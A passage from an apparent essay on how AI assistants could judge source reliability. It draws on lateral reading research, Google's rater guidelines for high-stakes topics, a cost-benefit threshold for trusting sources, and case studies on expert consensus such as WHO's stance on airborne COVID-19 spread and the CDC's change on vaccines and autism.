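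Fact-checkers were the slowest to find Welch's name because they read through the search results before clicking and then confirmed the answer elsewhere. The students were the quickest, but they often took the name from a partisan site and stopped there.

The study was small, and Wineburg and McGrew accept that different websites might have produced different results. They also wrote the rubrics, and a critic could object that they ranked the two medical organisations partly on politics. The minimum wage task is more persuasive because who runs a website is a matter of fact. But the site's publisher had hidden who ran it, so the task favoured anyone who left the site. Lateral reading would probably help less with a site that is open about its owners but careless with facts.

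Two later studies support the general finding. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* describes a trial that randomly assigned whole classrooms across an urban school district. Students who learned the method improved significantly at judging credibility. In *Civic Preparation for the Digital Age*, Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2022) studied 263 college students and found that most used ineffective strategies, many of which matched the advice on college websites.

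### The CRAAP checklist

A good deal of that advice takes the form of the CRAAP test. The version in Meriam Library's *Evaluating Information* (2010), from California State University, Chico, has 25 questions under five headings:

- Currency: is the information recent enough, and do the links work?
- Relevance: does it answer the question, at the right level?
- Authority: who wrote it, what are their credentials, and does the web address reveal anything?
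- Accuracy: is there evidence, can the reader verify it elsewhere, and are there spelling mistakes?
- Purpose: is it there to inform, persuade, sell or entertain, and is it biased?

The College's article on bullying would do well on many of these because it has a doctor's name, an abstract, references to real journals and a .org address. Wineburg and McGrew argue that checklists direct students to the features that are easiest to manipulate, and may make students easier to deceive. A report quoted by Nieman Lab (2019) similarly criticizes the test as "inconsistent with how expert evaluators reached sound judgments".

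That criticism is a little harsh. Two of the library's questions are whether the reader can verify any of the information in another source and whether they have looked at a variety of sources. But there is no question about what other people say about the publisher, and a student in a hurry can tick most of the boxes without leaving the page. The checklist also covers things that lateral reading can miss, such as whether an article from an excellent publisher is ten years out of date.

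Google's raters examine the page and also have to research its reputation. An assistant that scores only the text of the pages it retrieves skips the reputation research, much like the nine students who never left the College's site. To read laterally, the assistant would have to run extra searches about its sources. These take time, but reputations usually change slowly, so a developer could store the results and reuse them.

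Searching alone may not be enough. One historian tried to investigate minimumwage.com but got a whole page of results from the Employment Policies Institute, the organisation behind it. Google's method of excluding the site's own pages from the search would have helped, but the institute's separate website would still have appeared. The fact-checkers could recognise which results were worth opening because they already knew a lot about news outlets and front groups.

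### Hard cases

Suppose a hospital pharmacist explains on a forum, under a username, why two drugs are dangerous together. Google accepts usernames on forums and doesn't count a missing reputation against people who post in a personal capacity. If the pharmacist published the same explanation on a medical website that gave no information about who ran it, the page would get the Lowest rating. The difference makes some sense for rating pages, because readers expect anonymity on a forum. It is less helpful to an assistant, because the explanation is equally true or false in both places. The post may well display real expertise, but a layperson can't distinguish that from a fluent imitation, and a model may struggle too. The assistant should treat the post as a lead and look for an identifiable source that confirms it. If there isn't one, the assistant should say that the claim comes from an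 anonymous post.

Reputation research is specific to the topic, so a great surgeon's reputation for surgery is no reason to take their investment advice. Levy uses the term "epistemic trespassing" for experts who pass judgement on questions outside their own field, and considers them unreliable when they contradict the specialists. But it is hard to know where a field ends. Levy discusses William Happer, a physicist who denies that humans are causing climate change. Calling Happer a trespasser isn't straightforward, because climate science depends on physics. Instead of going by job title, an assistant could check whether the person has published research on the particular question and what specialists make of it. This would be more informative than knowing that Happer is a physicist, though it relies on the specialists being worth trusting.

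Google's rule treats a new site with no record as neutral, which is fair to honest newcomers but also benefits dishonest ones, since a fraudster with a terrible reputation can buy a new web address and start again. Researching the people behind the site helps, because an epidemiologist who starts a blog, for example, already has a record. A rater scores one page and can leave reputation out, but an assistant has to choose between pages and, all else being equal, will always choose the one with the good record. The rule therefore protects a new site from a low rating but won't get it cited, so established institutions keep an advantage.

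The last case is an official body with an interest in the answer. Imagine a health ministry that publishes both the rules for getting on a surgical waiting list and a claim that its reforms have cut waiting times. The ministry is the best possible source for the rules, because it makes them, but it is judging its own work when it says the reforms succeeded. Google warns about conflicts of interest and says that pages can be harmful even if they seem official. But a Page Quality rating covers the whole page, so both claims get the same score. An assistant should cite the ministry for the rules and look for an independent source, such as an auditor, on the results. Similarly, a manufacturer is the obvious source for a car's length but a poor one for whether the car is better than its rivals.

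### Is it circular?

Google tells raters to look up reputations on Google, and suggests Wikipedia as a place to start. There are two separate worries about this.

Google's ranking affects which articles a rater finds about a site, those articles affect the rating, and Google uses ratings to train parts of its ranking. A mistake could therefore reinforce itself. If a false accusation against a small clinic ranks first for the clinic's name, raters will tend to mark the clinic down, and their scores will make the original ranking look right. An assistant could reduce this problem by checking a site's reputation with a different search engine from the one that supplied its sources, or with several.

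The second worry would remain even with a perfect search engine. To decide whether to trust one source, the rater has to trust others, and those need checking too. Levy argues that criteria like Goldman's can only extend trust that people already have. Both sides of a dispute care about credentials, but each respects those that its own trusted institutions issue or endorse. Climate sceptics could point to Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. They can also answer the argument from consensus by saying that climate scientists are guilty of groupthink, and showing that the sceptics are wrong would take real knowledge of the field. Someone who starts out trusting the wrong people can follow all five of Goldman's criteria and end up more confident in a false belief.

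The fact-checkers used Google and Wikipedia and did better than everyone else, which is some evidence that lateral reading works. But the researchers drew their idea of the right answer from much the same kinds of source, so a determined sceptic could call this evidence circular too.

The best reply is that some chains of trust end in direct observation. One fact-checker searched for the Employment Policies Institute, found an entry on a website called SourceWatch, and followed its citation to a radio story. There a *New York Times* reporter described visiting the institute and seeing no evidence that it had an office. Google's Cleveland Clinic example similarly suggests confirming Wikipedia's praise of the hospital in the news articles that the entry cites, so the rater can use Wikipedia to find evidence without having to trust it. Goldman's track records answer the objection in the same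 way, because people who disagree about whom to trust can still agree that the eclipse happened or that the car now starts.

This reply works well against fake shops and front groups, where somebody can observe the decisive facts. It is much weaker in long-running scientific disputes, because the two sides often disagree about what would count as success. For example, economists and epidemiologists who argued over Covid lockdowns couldn't settle their dispute by pointing to their track records. Levy adds that when a track record is easy to assess, people have usually assessed it already and the dispute is over.

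Unlike a rater with a few minutes, a developer could measure how often each publisher was right across thousands of old claims whose truth has since become clear, such as forecasts, early reports of events and medical findings that others later tried to replicate. The results would still depend on who decided what turned out to be true, and many subjects would offer too few clear cases. But such a record would give the assistant some evidence about publishers that didn't come from their reputations.

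## High-stakes topics and the stricter standard they trigger

How often a publisher needs to be right depends on the consequences of its errors. A track record of being right nine times out of ten is good enough for music awards but far from good enough for drug doses. Google therefore tells its raters to hold pages on some topics to a stricter standard.

### What makes a topic high-stakes

High-stakes topics are those where bad content could seriously harm people or society. The current edition of Google's *Search Quality Evaluator Guidelines* (2025) includes harm to people other than the reader. For example, bad advice about a child's fever could harm the child rather than the parent who reads it.

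A topic can be dangerous in two ways:

- The topic is harmful in itself, as with self-harm, criminal acts and violent extremism.
- The topic is harmless, but wrong information about it could hurt people. Google's examples include the symptoms of a heart attack, how to invest money, what to do in an earthquake and who can vote.

An assistant needs different rules for topics that are harmful in themselves and topics where the danger comes from error. A stricter standard for sources mainly helps with the second kind. Better sources make an answer about heart attacks safer, but accurate instructions for a murder are worse than inaccurate ones. When a topic is harmful in itself, the developer has to decide what the assistant should say at all, and no rule for selecting sources can settle that.

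Google sorts the possible harm into four categories:

- health or safety, including emotional health and safety online
- financial security, meaning people's ability to support themselves and their families
- government, civics and society, including elections and trust in public institutions
- other harm to people or society

Almost anything could fit under these headings, so Google limits them. A page about rainbows could infect visitors' computers, but that doesn't make rainbows a high-stakes topic. Google says "many or most" topics are not high-stakes and the rest lie on a spectrum.

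| Kind of content | Clearly high-stakes | Possibly high-stakes | Unlikely to be high-stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Evacuation routes for a tsunami | Weather forecast | Music award winners |
| Advice | When to go to the emergency room | How often to replace a toothbrush | How often to wash jeans |
| Opinion | Why a racial group is inferior | Why an exercise is inferior | Why a rock band is inferior |
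| News | Ongoing violence | A car accident | A local school basketball game |
| Social media | The Tide Pod challenge, which caused deaths | A hot sauce challenge | A music video |
| Shopping | Buying prescription drugs | A review of a type of car | Buying pencils |

Raters who can't decide whether a topic is high-stakes should consider whether a careful person would seek out experts or highly trusted sources to prevent harm, and whether even minor inaccuracies could do damage. If so, the topic is probably high-stakes. It probably isn't if most people would be content just to ask their friends.

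Google's two questions usually lead to the same answer, but the one about the careful person concerns danger, while the one about asking friends concerns custom. They can conflict, since plenty of people would ask a friend whether a wild mushroom is safe to eat or which shares to buy. Google doesn't say what to do then, though it seems to follow custom in its own example of a car review, where it notes that cars are big purchases but many people ask friends and family about them. An assistant should give priority to the question about the careful person, because casual habits sometimes get people hurt.

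### What the label changes

The YMYL label makes the existing criteria stricter. It doesn't add a score of its own, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining YMYL*. A mild inaccuracy on an informational page is enough to show a lack of E-E-A-T if the topic is high-stakes, and a page gets the Lowest rating if its creator plainly lacks the expertise the topic needs.

Google's documentation says that its ranking systems similarly give "even more weight" to signs of strong E-E-A-T on these topics. Internal documents that leaked in 2024 contained two fields, ymylHealthScore and ymylNewsScore, for the output of software that classifies high-stakes content. The names suggest that Google scores health and news separately, but they don't show how much the scores affect ranking.

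### Where experience is enough

Google doesn't always require an expert, even on a high-stakes topic. People who are ill or struggling with money often want to hear from others who have been through the same thing, and a page of facts may not help with that.

| Topic | Personal experience is enough for | Experts are needed for |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep during pregnancy | How to arrange pillows comfortably | Which sleep medications are safe |
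| Liver cancer treatment | How patients are coping with it | The treatment options and life expectancy under each |
| Tax forms | A funny video about how frustrating they are | How to fill them out |
| Saving for retirement | Customers' reviews of savings services | How much to save and what to invest in |
| Voting | Why someone thinks local elections matter | Who can vote and how to register |

Within each topic, the standard depends on the kind of claim. A cancer patient knows better than any oncologist what the treatment felt like, but can't tell from one case which treatment works best. Similarly, someone who hates tax forms is a good source on what that frustration is like.

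Pages about personal experience still have to be safe and consistent with expert consensus. Google accepts the pillow tip, for example, only if the sleeping position is safe for the baby, which no one can judge just from having slept well. An assistant could cite a mother on what was comfortable, but it would need a medical source on safety. Similarly, customers of a retirement service can report whether it answers the phone, but they may not know for decades whether its investments were good.

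An assistant can follow Google's distinction more closely than Google's raters can, because it can choose a source for each sentence, while a rater must give a whole page one score.

### How the definition has changed

According to Rijo, the March 2013 edition already had the category and applied it to pages that could affect a person's "current or future well being". The examples included any page people used for monetary transactions, so most online shops qualified.

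The May 2019 edition still defined high-stakes topics largely by type of page. It listed shopping and financial transactions, financial information, medical information, legal information, news or official information that citizens need, and other topics such as child adoption and car safety. It also counted threats to people's future happiness, which the current definition leaves out. Search Engine Land's *Google search quality guidelines update expand YMYL category* (2021) reported that Google expanded the "Groups of people" subcategory in October 2021.

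The biggest change came in July 2022. Search Engine Land's *Google search quality rater guidelines update* reports that Google removed its seven categories (news, civics and law, finance, shopping, health and safety, groups of people, and other) and defined the topics by their potential for harm instead. Google's change log, quoted in Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters guidelines updated today*, described a new focus on topics that need "a high level of accuracy to prevent significant harm". The spectrum and the table of examples date from this edition.

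Google no longer treats ordinary shopping as high-stakes. In 2019, a shop selling pencils qualified because it took payments, whereas now the product itself must be capable of serious harm. Google also added a separate class for topics that are dangerous in themselves and stated explicitly that the harm could fall on people other than the reader.

Raters probably find it easier to recognise a shop than to estimate potential harm, so the new definition may have made Google's ratings less consistent. But it suits an assistant much better, because a question in a conversation doesn't have a page type.

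In September 2025 Google renamed the "Society" category "Government, Civics & Society". Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gains AI Overview & YMYL Definitions* (2025) shows the old and new definitions side by side. The old one listed groups of people, issues of public interest and trust in public institutions, followed by "etc". The new one replaces "etc" with election and voting information and any other informational topic about government, civics or society that affects people's lives.

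Search Engine Journal's *Google Expands YMYL Guidelines To Cover Election & Civic Content* treated the update as bringing elections into the category. Google told Search Engine Land that the update "makes no change to our rating guidance". Google is right about elections, because the January 2025 edition already gave "who can vote" as an example of a topic where errors are dangerous and already reserved information about registering to vote for experts. The update removed no topics from the category, and the closing phrase about other civic topics is more of an expansion, at least in its wording, since it could include the rules for a parking permit.

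### A threshold for relying on a source

Google doesn't put a number on its stricter standard, but a developer can get one from a simple calculation. This calculation is an illustration, not Google's formula.

Suppose an assistant is deciding whether to rely on a source for some claim. Let p be the probability that the source is right, B the benefit to the user if it is right, and H the harm if it is wrong, both compared with giving no answer. Relying on the source is then worth p × B − (1 − p) × H on average, and giving no answer is worth zero. The assistant should rely on the source only if

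p > H ÷ (B + H)

If the benefit and the harm are both 1, the threshold is 0.5, and any source that is more likely right than wrong meets it. If the harm is 19 and the benefit is still 1, the threshold rises to 0.95.

In the example from the discussion of Goldman, one expert's endorsement made a claim 80% likely to be true, which is enough if the harm of an error is less than four times the benefit of a correct answer. A second, independent endorsement brought it to about 94%, just short of 0.95, and a third would raise it to about 98%. An assistant can therefore meet a stricter standard by finding additional independent sources or more distinguished ones.

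Information that is dangerous when wrong is often very valuable when right, a point the rater guidelines mostly omit. If B and H are both 19, the calculated threshold falls back to 0.5. Higher stakes justify a stricter standard only when the harm of an error grows faster than the benefit of a correct answer.

For many medical questions, a wrong answer can do more harm than a correct answer does good. Someone who gets no answer from an assistant can often ask a pharmacist, so a correct answer saves them a little trouble, while false reassurance could stop them from getting treatment. But people who can't reach a pharmacist or afford a doctor benefit more from a correct answer, so a rule that is too strict will hurt them most.

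The formula's weak point is that p is hard to estimate. Nobody can tell from a web page whether it has a 95% or a 99% chance of being right, and a model's estimate may be badly off. The formula is more useful for comparing cases, and computing it for every sentence would be a mistake.

### Three hard cases

Someone who has told an assistant about their anorexia asks how many calories are in a bowl of porridge. The question is harmless for most people, and a rough figure is enough, but even an accurate figure might worsen this person's illness.

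Google's harm screen focuses on the most vulnerable reader, which makes sense for a page that anyone can open. An assistant that applied the same screen to every question would have to treat all questions about food as dangerous. Assistants can instead respond to what each person has disclosed. When a disclosure makes a calorie question risky, a more reliable calorie table wouldn't help, so the assistant has to change its answer rather than its source.

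Google treats how often to replace a toothbrush as a borderline topic, but it may be a serious question for someone whose immune system is weak after chemotherapy. In that case, a lifestyle blog that would be adequate for anyone else is not a good enough source.

Stakes can also rise in the middle of a conversation. Suppose a user asks how to remove limescale from a toilet, and the assistant recommends vinegar, based on a household blog. The user then mentions that there is already bleach in the bowl. Mixing vinegar with bleach releases chlorine gas, so the tip is now dangerous. The assistant has to withdraw the advice it gave under the lower standard, as well as choose better sources from then on. Raters don't face this problem, since they judge one page or one query at a time.

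The third case is a wildfire near a village. The council's web page is three hours old, and the only recent information comes from neighbours posting on a local forum. A neighbour who can see the road can tell at least as well as any expert whether a tree has fallen across it. A strict rule would still exclude the posts, because evacuation is clearly a high-stakes topic.

The right threshold depends on what the neighbour reports. Suppose a correct report is worth 10, whether it is that the north road is blocked or that it is clear, and there is another safe road out. If a report that the road is blocked is wrong, people take a longer route and lose perhaps 2. If a report that it is clear is wrong, they may drive into the fire, a loss of perhaps 90. The thresholds are then about 0.17 for "blocked" and 0.9 for "clear". The assistant could reasonably pass on a single report that the road is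 blocked, with the post's time and origin, but it shouldn't tell anyone the road is clear on the same evidence. Instructions from the emergency services should come first in either case.

### Topic, query or user?

The stakes depend on the decision a reader is about to make. Google has good reason to use the topic as a convenient substitute, because a rater doesn't know who will read the page or what they will do next.

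An assistant often has more context about a request. A sensible rule would let the topic set a minimum standard and let the query and the user raise it. Lowering the standard is riskier. A novelist writing about a character's heart attack can tolerate a small medical error, but the assistant may have misunderstood the request, or the user may remember the answer when a real person has chest pains.

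Raising the standard also has drawbacks. Guessing at someone's illness from their old conversations is intrusive, and many people would resent being treated as fragile. The assistant should rely mainly on what users choose to disclose, and ask a question when one missing fact could change the answer. In the bleach case, asking "Is there anything else in the bowl?" would have been enough.

### What companies do

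Google's handling of questions about liver tests shows how hard it is to fix AI health summaries one query at a time. *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm* (Gregory, 2026) reports that the company removed some AI Overviews in January 2026 after a *Guardian* investigation found false and misleading health information. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) identifies two of the affected searches, for the normal range for liver blood tests and for liver function tests.

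Google's AI Overviews gave ranges for test results without accounting for age, sex or ethnicity, according to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026). A range that is right for one patient can be wrong for another, so an assistant could copy it correctly from a good source and still mislead somebody. Many people who ask for a range are probably looking at their own results, even though the question looks like a request for a simple fact.

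Google removed the summaries only for particular phrases. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* (2026) reported that slightly different wordings could still produce them, so a patient who phrased the question differently could still see one. Google told the *Guardian* that it doesn't comment on individual removals but takes action when summaries lack context.

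OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how its models should behave. The October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) gives incorrect medication dosages as an example of a model understanding a task but making a mistake in carrying it out. Its remedies include avoiding factual errors, expressing uncertainty and giving users what they need to make their own decisions. It also allows rules to vary with user characteristics such as age. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists a default rule from an earlier edition for models to provide information "without giving regulated advice".

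On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that minimising harm now includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and that care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. A new subsection explains how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people want. These changes are closer to judging stakes by the decision and the user than by a list of topics, but they leave more to the model's judgement and don't set a threshold for sources.

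Companies can also treat a topic differently by labelling sources or building a separate product. Since 22 October 2025, Google has automatically added the words "Not a government website" to many search ads for government documents and services, under a policy described in its *Update to the "Other restricted businesses"* (2025). An assistant could put a similar label on a citation, so that users don't mistake a visa agency for the government. OpenAI has a version of ChatGPT for healthcare organisations, and *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* announced improved clinical answers for it in November 2026. Clinicians are better than most patients at spotting a mistake, but if they miss one, their patients bear the harm.

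### When to decline

Refusing to discuss high-stakes topics would leave people without good information when it matters most, though it would be the simplest policy. For OpenAI, a blanket refusal would also break a commitment in its 2025 Model Spec that people should have "easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information" from its consumer products.

If no source passes the threshold, an assistant can often describe the evidence and say how thin it is. This works when the user can act on the warning, such as by checking the road before setting off. It works less well for a drug dose, because the user may remember the number and forget the caveat. If the only sources for a child's dose are forum posts, the assistant should decline to give a figure, explain why, and refer the parent to a pharmacist or doctor. It can still explain what the drug is for and which overdose symptoms need an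 ambulance, if it has good sources for those.

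## Agreement with experts as the test of accuracy

Most raters can't tell whether a child's dose of medicine is right, and they have only a few minutes to find out. Google therefore has them judge accuracy on high-stakes topics partly by whether a page agrees with expert consensus. An AI assistant could do the same if it can find the consensus and the consensus is usually right.

### Harmfully misleading information

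The consensus test matters most in Google's harm screen. A harmfully misleading page fails it even if the author believes what the page says. Google distinguishes three kinds of harmful claim.

| Kind of claim | What is wrong with it | Google's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly inaccurate | Straightforward, widely accepted facts refute it | A world leader has died (when they haven't); a false election date |
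| Against expert consensus | It contradicts what authorities in the field widely agree on | Lemons cure cancer; lottery tickets are a guaranteed way to save for retirement |
| Unsubstantiated | No reasonable facts or evidence support it | The US government planned the 9/11 attacks; world leaders are lizard people |

A rater can check an election date in seconds, but has to find out what oncologists think before rejecting a claimed cancer cure. For unsubstantiated theories, Google tells raters to consider whether the claim seems wildly improbable and whether independent, trustworthy sources verify it. The first test relies on the rater's sense of what is improbable, which may be poor.

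The claim must be harmful as well as wrong. Google also exempts pages that contain only:

- entertainment on topics that aren't high-stakes, such as satire, astrology and urban legends
- personal preferences and value judgements, as in a film review
- claims that are "reasonably debatable" because there is no single established answer
- trivial errors, such as the wrong height for a celebrity

The most important exemption is for debatable claims. Google's example is an argument about which healthcare systems work best, and a page can be thoroughly one-sided and still pass. But Google doesn't specify how much disagreement makes a question debatable. A few scientists deny that HIV causes AIDS, and Miller, in *Scientific Consensus and Expert Testimony in Courts*, reasonably holds that there is a consensus anyway. Raters have to guess where, between a handful of dissenters and an even split,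 a question becomes debatable.

Google added more detailed examples of misleading pages and hoaxes in 2017. In July 2022, according to Search Engine Land (2022), it added a section warning that even expert or authoritative sources can publish harmful content. The current guidelines require a Lowest rating for harmfully misleading information "regardless of the source". This safeguard is valuable but hard to use, because a rater who suspects that a health ministry is wrong needs another authority to confirm the suspicion.

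### The argument for consensus

Google doesn't set out an argument for the test, but the reasoning is presumably something like this:

1. A non-expert can find out what the expert consensus is.
2. The consensus is more likely to be right than a lone page that contradicts it.
3. Departing from the consensus on a high-stakes topic risks serious harm.

A non-expert who has to choose should therefore go with the consensus. In *The Consensus Rule*, Cheng proposes much the same for American courts. Jurors would decide whether the scientific community believes that a drug causes a disease, instead of deciding for themselves whether it does. Cheng thinks laypeople are better equipped to answer the first question.

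### Can a non-expert find the consensus?

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, argues that anyone with a high school education and access to the web can find out whether experts agree. Anderson recommends three kinds of evidence: reviews of the scientific literature, surveys of experts, and consensus statements by leaders in the field. For climate change, Anderson found all three starting from the Wikipedia article at the top of a Google search. In one survey of published papers, 75% endorsed or assumed human-caused warming, 25% took no position, and none rejected it.

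Climate change is an unusually easy case because few scientific questions have attracted so many surveys. A more serious objection is that outsiders see only the agreement that experts choose to show them. Miller notes that experts sometimes hide their disagreements to protect their status, attract funding or avoid confusing the public. People who read only a joint statement can't tell how many experts disagreed but kept quiet.

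The best reply is that some of Anderson's evidence is much harder to stage than a committee statement, because a committee can't easily arrange for hundreds of papers by rival research groups to reach the same conclusion. An assistant should therefore give a review of the literature more weight than an announcement that experts agree. If it finds no consensus, it should suspend judgement, as Anderson advises laypeople to do.

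### Is the consensus more likely to be right?

Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites evidence that expert judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgements, or even than chance, and adds that experts are vulnerable to much the same biases as novices. This is a good reason to distrust a pundit's forecast, but it has less force on settled questions, where experts are reporting what many studies have found.

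Herding is a bigger threat because it affects the consensus itself. An article in Skeptic describes how researchers who doubt the accepted view may keep quiet, so nobody challenges it or collects new evidence.

Suppose ten of the experts from the earlier example, who endorse 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, all endorse a claim that started with a 50% chance of being true. If they judged independently, the claim is almost certainly true. But if there is a 10% chance that nine of them followed the tenth, the probability that the claim is true is only about 90%, because all ten are far more likely to agree when nine follow one than when each judges independently.

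If nine experts endorse the claim and one rejects it, they can't be a herd of this kind, so the probability rises above 99.99%. A little open dissent can therefore make a consensus more credible. But real herds aren't always unanimous, and a company can pay for dissent, so the dissenter should be a specialist with no stake in the answer.

Coady's *When experts disagree* argues that Goldman was too quick to dismiss opinions that depend on one another. For example, someone who chooses carefully whom to follow gives us some evidence that the person they chose is reliable. This strengthens the case for relying on consensus, but only if the followers choose carefully.

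To address herding, Miller argues that a layperson should defer to a consensus only if shared knowledge is the best explanation for it. Among other things, the experts must mean the same things by their terms, and different lines of evidence, such as animal and human studies, must support the same conclusion.

Miller argues that American courts got this wrong in the 1980s and early 1990s with Bendectin, a morning sickness drug that plaintiffs blamed for birth defects. The courts relied partly on a consensus that the drug was safe, but Miller thinks that consensus wasn't based on knowledge. The US regulator approved a drug with the same active ingredients in 2013, so the consensus was probably right even if the courts had poor reasons for trusting it.

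These objections show that a consensus can deserve less confidence than it seems to. They don't make the lone page more reliable than the consensus, because most people who contradict oncologists about lemons are wrong.

### Does departing from the consensus do harm?

People can also come to harm by following a mistaken consensus, or by waiting for one to form. *Science for Pandemic Preparedness*, an article on precaution in public health, reports that at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization (WHO) waited for sufficient evidence before warning that the virus spread between people. The article adds that an independent panel later concluded that WHO should have told countries to assume the virus spread this way until evidence showed otherwise.

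The best reply is that a consensus about the facts doesn't determine what people should do while the facts are uncertain. An assistant can tell people that experts haven't confirmed a danger and still suggest a simple precaution. Opening a window unnecessarily does no more harm than making a room cold, whereas replacing chemotherapy with lemons could kill someone. The third premise is true of some departures from consensus but not others, so an assistant has to consider the particular action.

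The argument supports treating expert consensus as a sensible default and strong evidence of the truth. It doesn't justify defining accuracy as agreement with experts, because under that definition nobody could ever find the experts wrong.

### Airborne spread of COVID-19

WHO's director-general called the new virus airborne at the organization's first international press conference on it, on 11 February 2020, then withdrew the word and said he had meant droplets. On 28 March, WHO tweeted "COVID-19 is NOT airborne" as a "fact check". *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game*, a study of the scientific dispute, recounts both events. According to the historical review *How did we get here*, WHO and other agencies accepted airborne spread only during certain medical procedures, such as putting a tube down a patient's throat.

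The tweet was much more confident than the evidence allowed. *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* finds that WHO had no direct evidence for droplet transmission. WHO inferred it from how easily people infected others nearby, which airborne particles could also explain. A report in *Nature* had already concluded that airborne transmission was possible. The field had also taken 70 years to recognise measles and chickenpox as airborne.

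The table applies today's guidelines to a page about how the virus spreads.

| Date | What happened | What a rater would probably have concluded | What an assistant should have said |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 March 2020 | WHO denied airborne spread | WHO's page is High or Highest; a page that contradicts it is inaccurate, and Lowest if it seems harmful | WHO says the virus isn't airborne, but some early research leaves the possibility open. Fresh air is a cheap precaution. |
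| July 2020 | 239 scientists in 32 countries asked WHO to revise its advice, and WHO found their evidence unconvincing | The question is reasonably debatable, so neither side loses marks for its position | Experts disagree. Until they know more, ventilate rooms and avoid crowded indoor spaces. |
| 23 December 2021 | WHO updated its website to say people could inhale infectious particles at short range | Pages that still deny airborne spread are inaccurate, including WHO's old fact check | The virus is airborne, and earlier official advice was wrong. |

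The account of the open letter comes from *Communicating scientific uncertainty in a rapidly evolving situation*, a study of Canadian news coverage. Daily Briefing's *The coronavirus is airborne* (2022) gives the date of the website change in its summary of Lewis's *Why the WHO took two years to say COVID is airborne* (2022). WHO had already accepted in July 2020 that it couldn't rule out airborne spread in crowded, badly ventilated rooms.

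The guidelines would have done worst in March 2020, when good advice was most urgent. Part of the difficulty was deciding whose consensus counted. *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health* notes that most of WHO's expert group on infection control were clinicians with a background in hospital infections. Through 2020 they seem to have given only limited attention to evidence about how tiny particles behave in air. A rater looking for authorities on an infectious disease would very likely have chosen the same kind of expert.

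An assistant could have given a better answer than WHO without knowing more, by distinguishing "nobody has shown that the virus is airborne" from "the virus is not airborne". It could then have weighed the harm each mistake would do. Needless ventilation does little damage, but false reassurance could have led people to sit together in stuffy rooms. Telling everyone to buy medical respirators would have risked more harm than recommending ventilation, because hospitals were short of protective equipment.

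This is partly hindsight. The dissenters turned out to be right about airborne spread, but plenty of other early claims about COVID-19 were wrong. An op-ed quoted in the Canadian study described "a churning sea of bad data, conflicting results and hyped headlines". An assistant that promoted every early paper that contradicted official advice would have misled many people, so assistants should have mentioned airborne spread only as a possibility.

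### Vaccines and autism on the CDC's website

WHO was slow to follow the evidence. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) moved away from it.

The CDC's website used to say that studies show "no link" between childhood vaccines and autism. The agency rewrote the page in November 2025, as reported in a strongly critical National Memo article, *Kennedy Violates Agreement On CDC Vaccine Guidance, Putting Millions At Risk* (2025). By July 2026 the page said that "vaccines do not cause autism" is "not an evidence-based claim", because studies haven't ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism (quoted in Pezzulo, 2026, *Let's Talk About the CDC's Warning on Vaccine Safety*). Funk (2026) reported in *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement* that the CDC kept this position when it updated the page that month.

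No study can rule out every possible effect. Studies can only show that any effect is too small to detect in a large number of children. By the CDC's standard, the claim that bread does not cause autism isn't evidence-based either. The change didn't reflect a new discovery. *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reports that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., was running his own research into the question, which had yet to produce evidence of a link by August 2026.

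Before November 2025, a rater could reasonably have given the CDC's page on vaccines and autism a High rating. After the CDC changed the page that month, it should have received Lowest, because it contradicted a well-established consensus and could discourage parents from vaccinating their children. But a hurried rater might well have trusted the CDC's name. An assistant should have told parents that large studies have found no link between vaccines and autism, that the CDC now disputes this on its website, and that the change was not based on new evidence of a link.

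An assistant that can use only official sources is in a worse position, because if a government page is wrong, it has no other source with which to correct it. On 29 September 2026 the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot advertised as giving "simple answers only from official government sources". In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder (2026), a doctor and medical correspondent, reports that its health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs. Gounder asked it 37 questions and found both right and wrong answers.

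When official advice changes, an assistant should look for the evidence behind the change. A better reading of the research supported WHO's revision in 2021, but no new finding supported the CDC's.

### Claims that erode trust in institutions

In defining unsubstantiated theories, Google singles out those "that could erode confidence in public institutions". Trust in institutions is also part of its definition of high-stakes topics.

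This trust matters because elections, courts and vaccination programmes depend on people's cooperation. A baseless story about rigged ballots can stop people voting even if it does no individual reader any harm.

Critics object that true accusations also erode confidence. Google's rule covers only claims without reasonable evidence, so it doesn't apply to a well-documented exposé. But a true accusation can look baseless at first. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated so that it could study the disease. Before journalists exposed the study, most people would have found such a claim very improbable. A diligent rater could have confirmed it from the researchers' own papers in medical journals, but perhaps not in a few minutes.

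The clause also invites political judgement, because people's politics strongly affect which institutions they trust. Gounder reports that Kennedy said AI could "free us from medical tyranny". Someone who agrees with him will think the clause protects that tyranny. But Kennedy now oversees the CDC, so the clause could equally protect the CDC from its critics.

An assistant's specification should leave the phrase out. Without it, an assistant can still identify a false story about ballots as false and harmful. The phrase mostly affects doubtful cases, where it leads the assistant to favour the institution instead of examining the evidence.

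### Ranking evidence instead of publishers

Medicine has standards that depend less on who published a claim. One is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which panels use when writing clinical guidelines. The panel rates its certainty about each outcome separately, because there may be good evidence that a drug relieves pain but poor evidence that it prolongs life.

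1. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty. Evidence from observational studies usually starts at low.
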